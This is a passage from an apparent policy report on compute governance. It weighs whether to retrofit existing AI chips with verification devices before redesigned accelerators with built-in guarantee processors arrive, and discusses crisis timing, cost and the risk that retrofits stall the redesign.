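An agreement might come suddenly, after an AI-enabled attack or a near miss, and negotiators would have to work with whatever chips the parties already owned. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as cases where a shared threat produced quick cooperation. Petrie and Aarne add that countries barred from buying Nvidia's newest chips would keep using older ones, which only a retrofit or a firmware update could make verifiable. Manufacturers could also make retrofit devices in factories that both sides monitor, without changing accelerator production.

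This argument supports developing retrofits now more than installing them. A state cannot wait for a crisis to start a two-to-four-year project, so tested designs and a stock of devices would have to exist beforehand. Baker and colleagues expect attached devices to work best where a small undeclared share of computing does little harm, so the case for them is weaker under agreements that cannot tolerate that. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, more than ten times the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

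### Retrofits as a bridge

Retrofits can also come first, with redesigned chips following. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that full flexHEG systems will appear mainly in new chips, with partial versions on some existing ones. Older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees, but retrofits could cover many of the declared ones in the meantime. Ansari proposes a similar sequence that uses accelerators' existing performance counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors where the stakes are higher.

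Much of the work on retrofits would carry over to a redesigned accelerator. Petrie and Aarne expect that engineers could reuse the circuits, code and checking methods developed for a NIC in a processor on the die. Designers would also learn how often installed devices fail and how operators try to defeat them before finalizing a chip design. Retrofitting first also makes sense because Baker and colleagues expect attached devices to suit the early years of an agreement, before falling compute requirements make small violations more dangerous.

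The timing could still make an elaborate retrofit a poor investment. If both projects started in January 2027, the retrofit would at best have almost six years of use before redesigned chips dominated. At worst, it would arrive after the new chips had taken over and be useful only for enforcing fixed caps on old hardware. Power probes, seals and cable taps are less risky in this respect because they are cheaper and need less integration.

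Retrofits also work as a stopgap only if somebody starts the redesign. Once retrofits were in place, chip designers would have less reason to accept the delay and cost of adding a new security block. An agreement could keep the redesign from stalling by setting a date after which every new accelerator must contain a guarantee processor, while requiring retrofit devices on older declared chips until their owners retire them.
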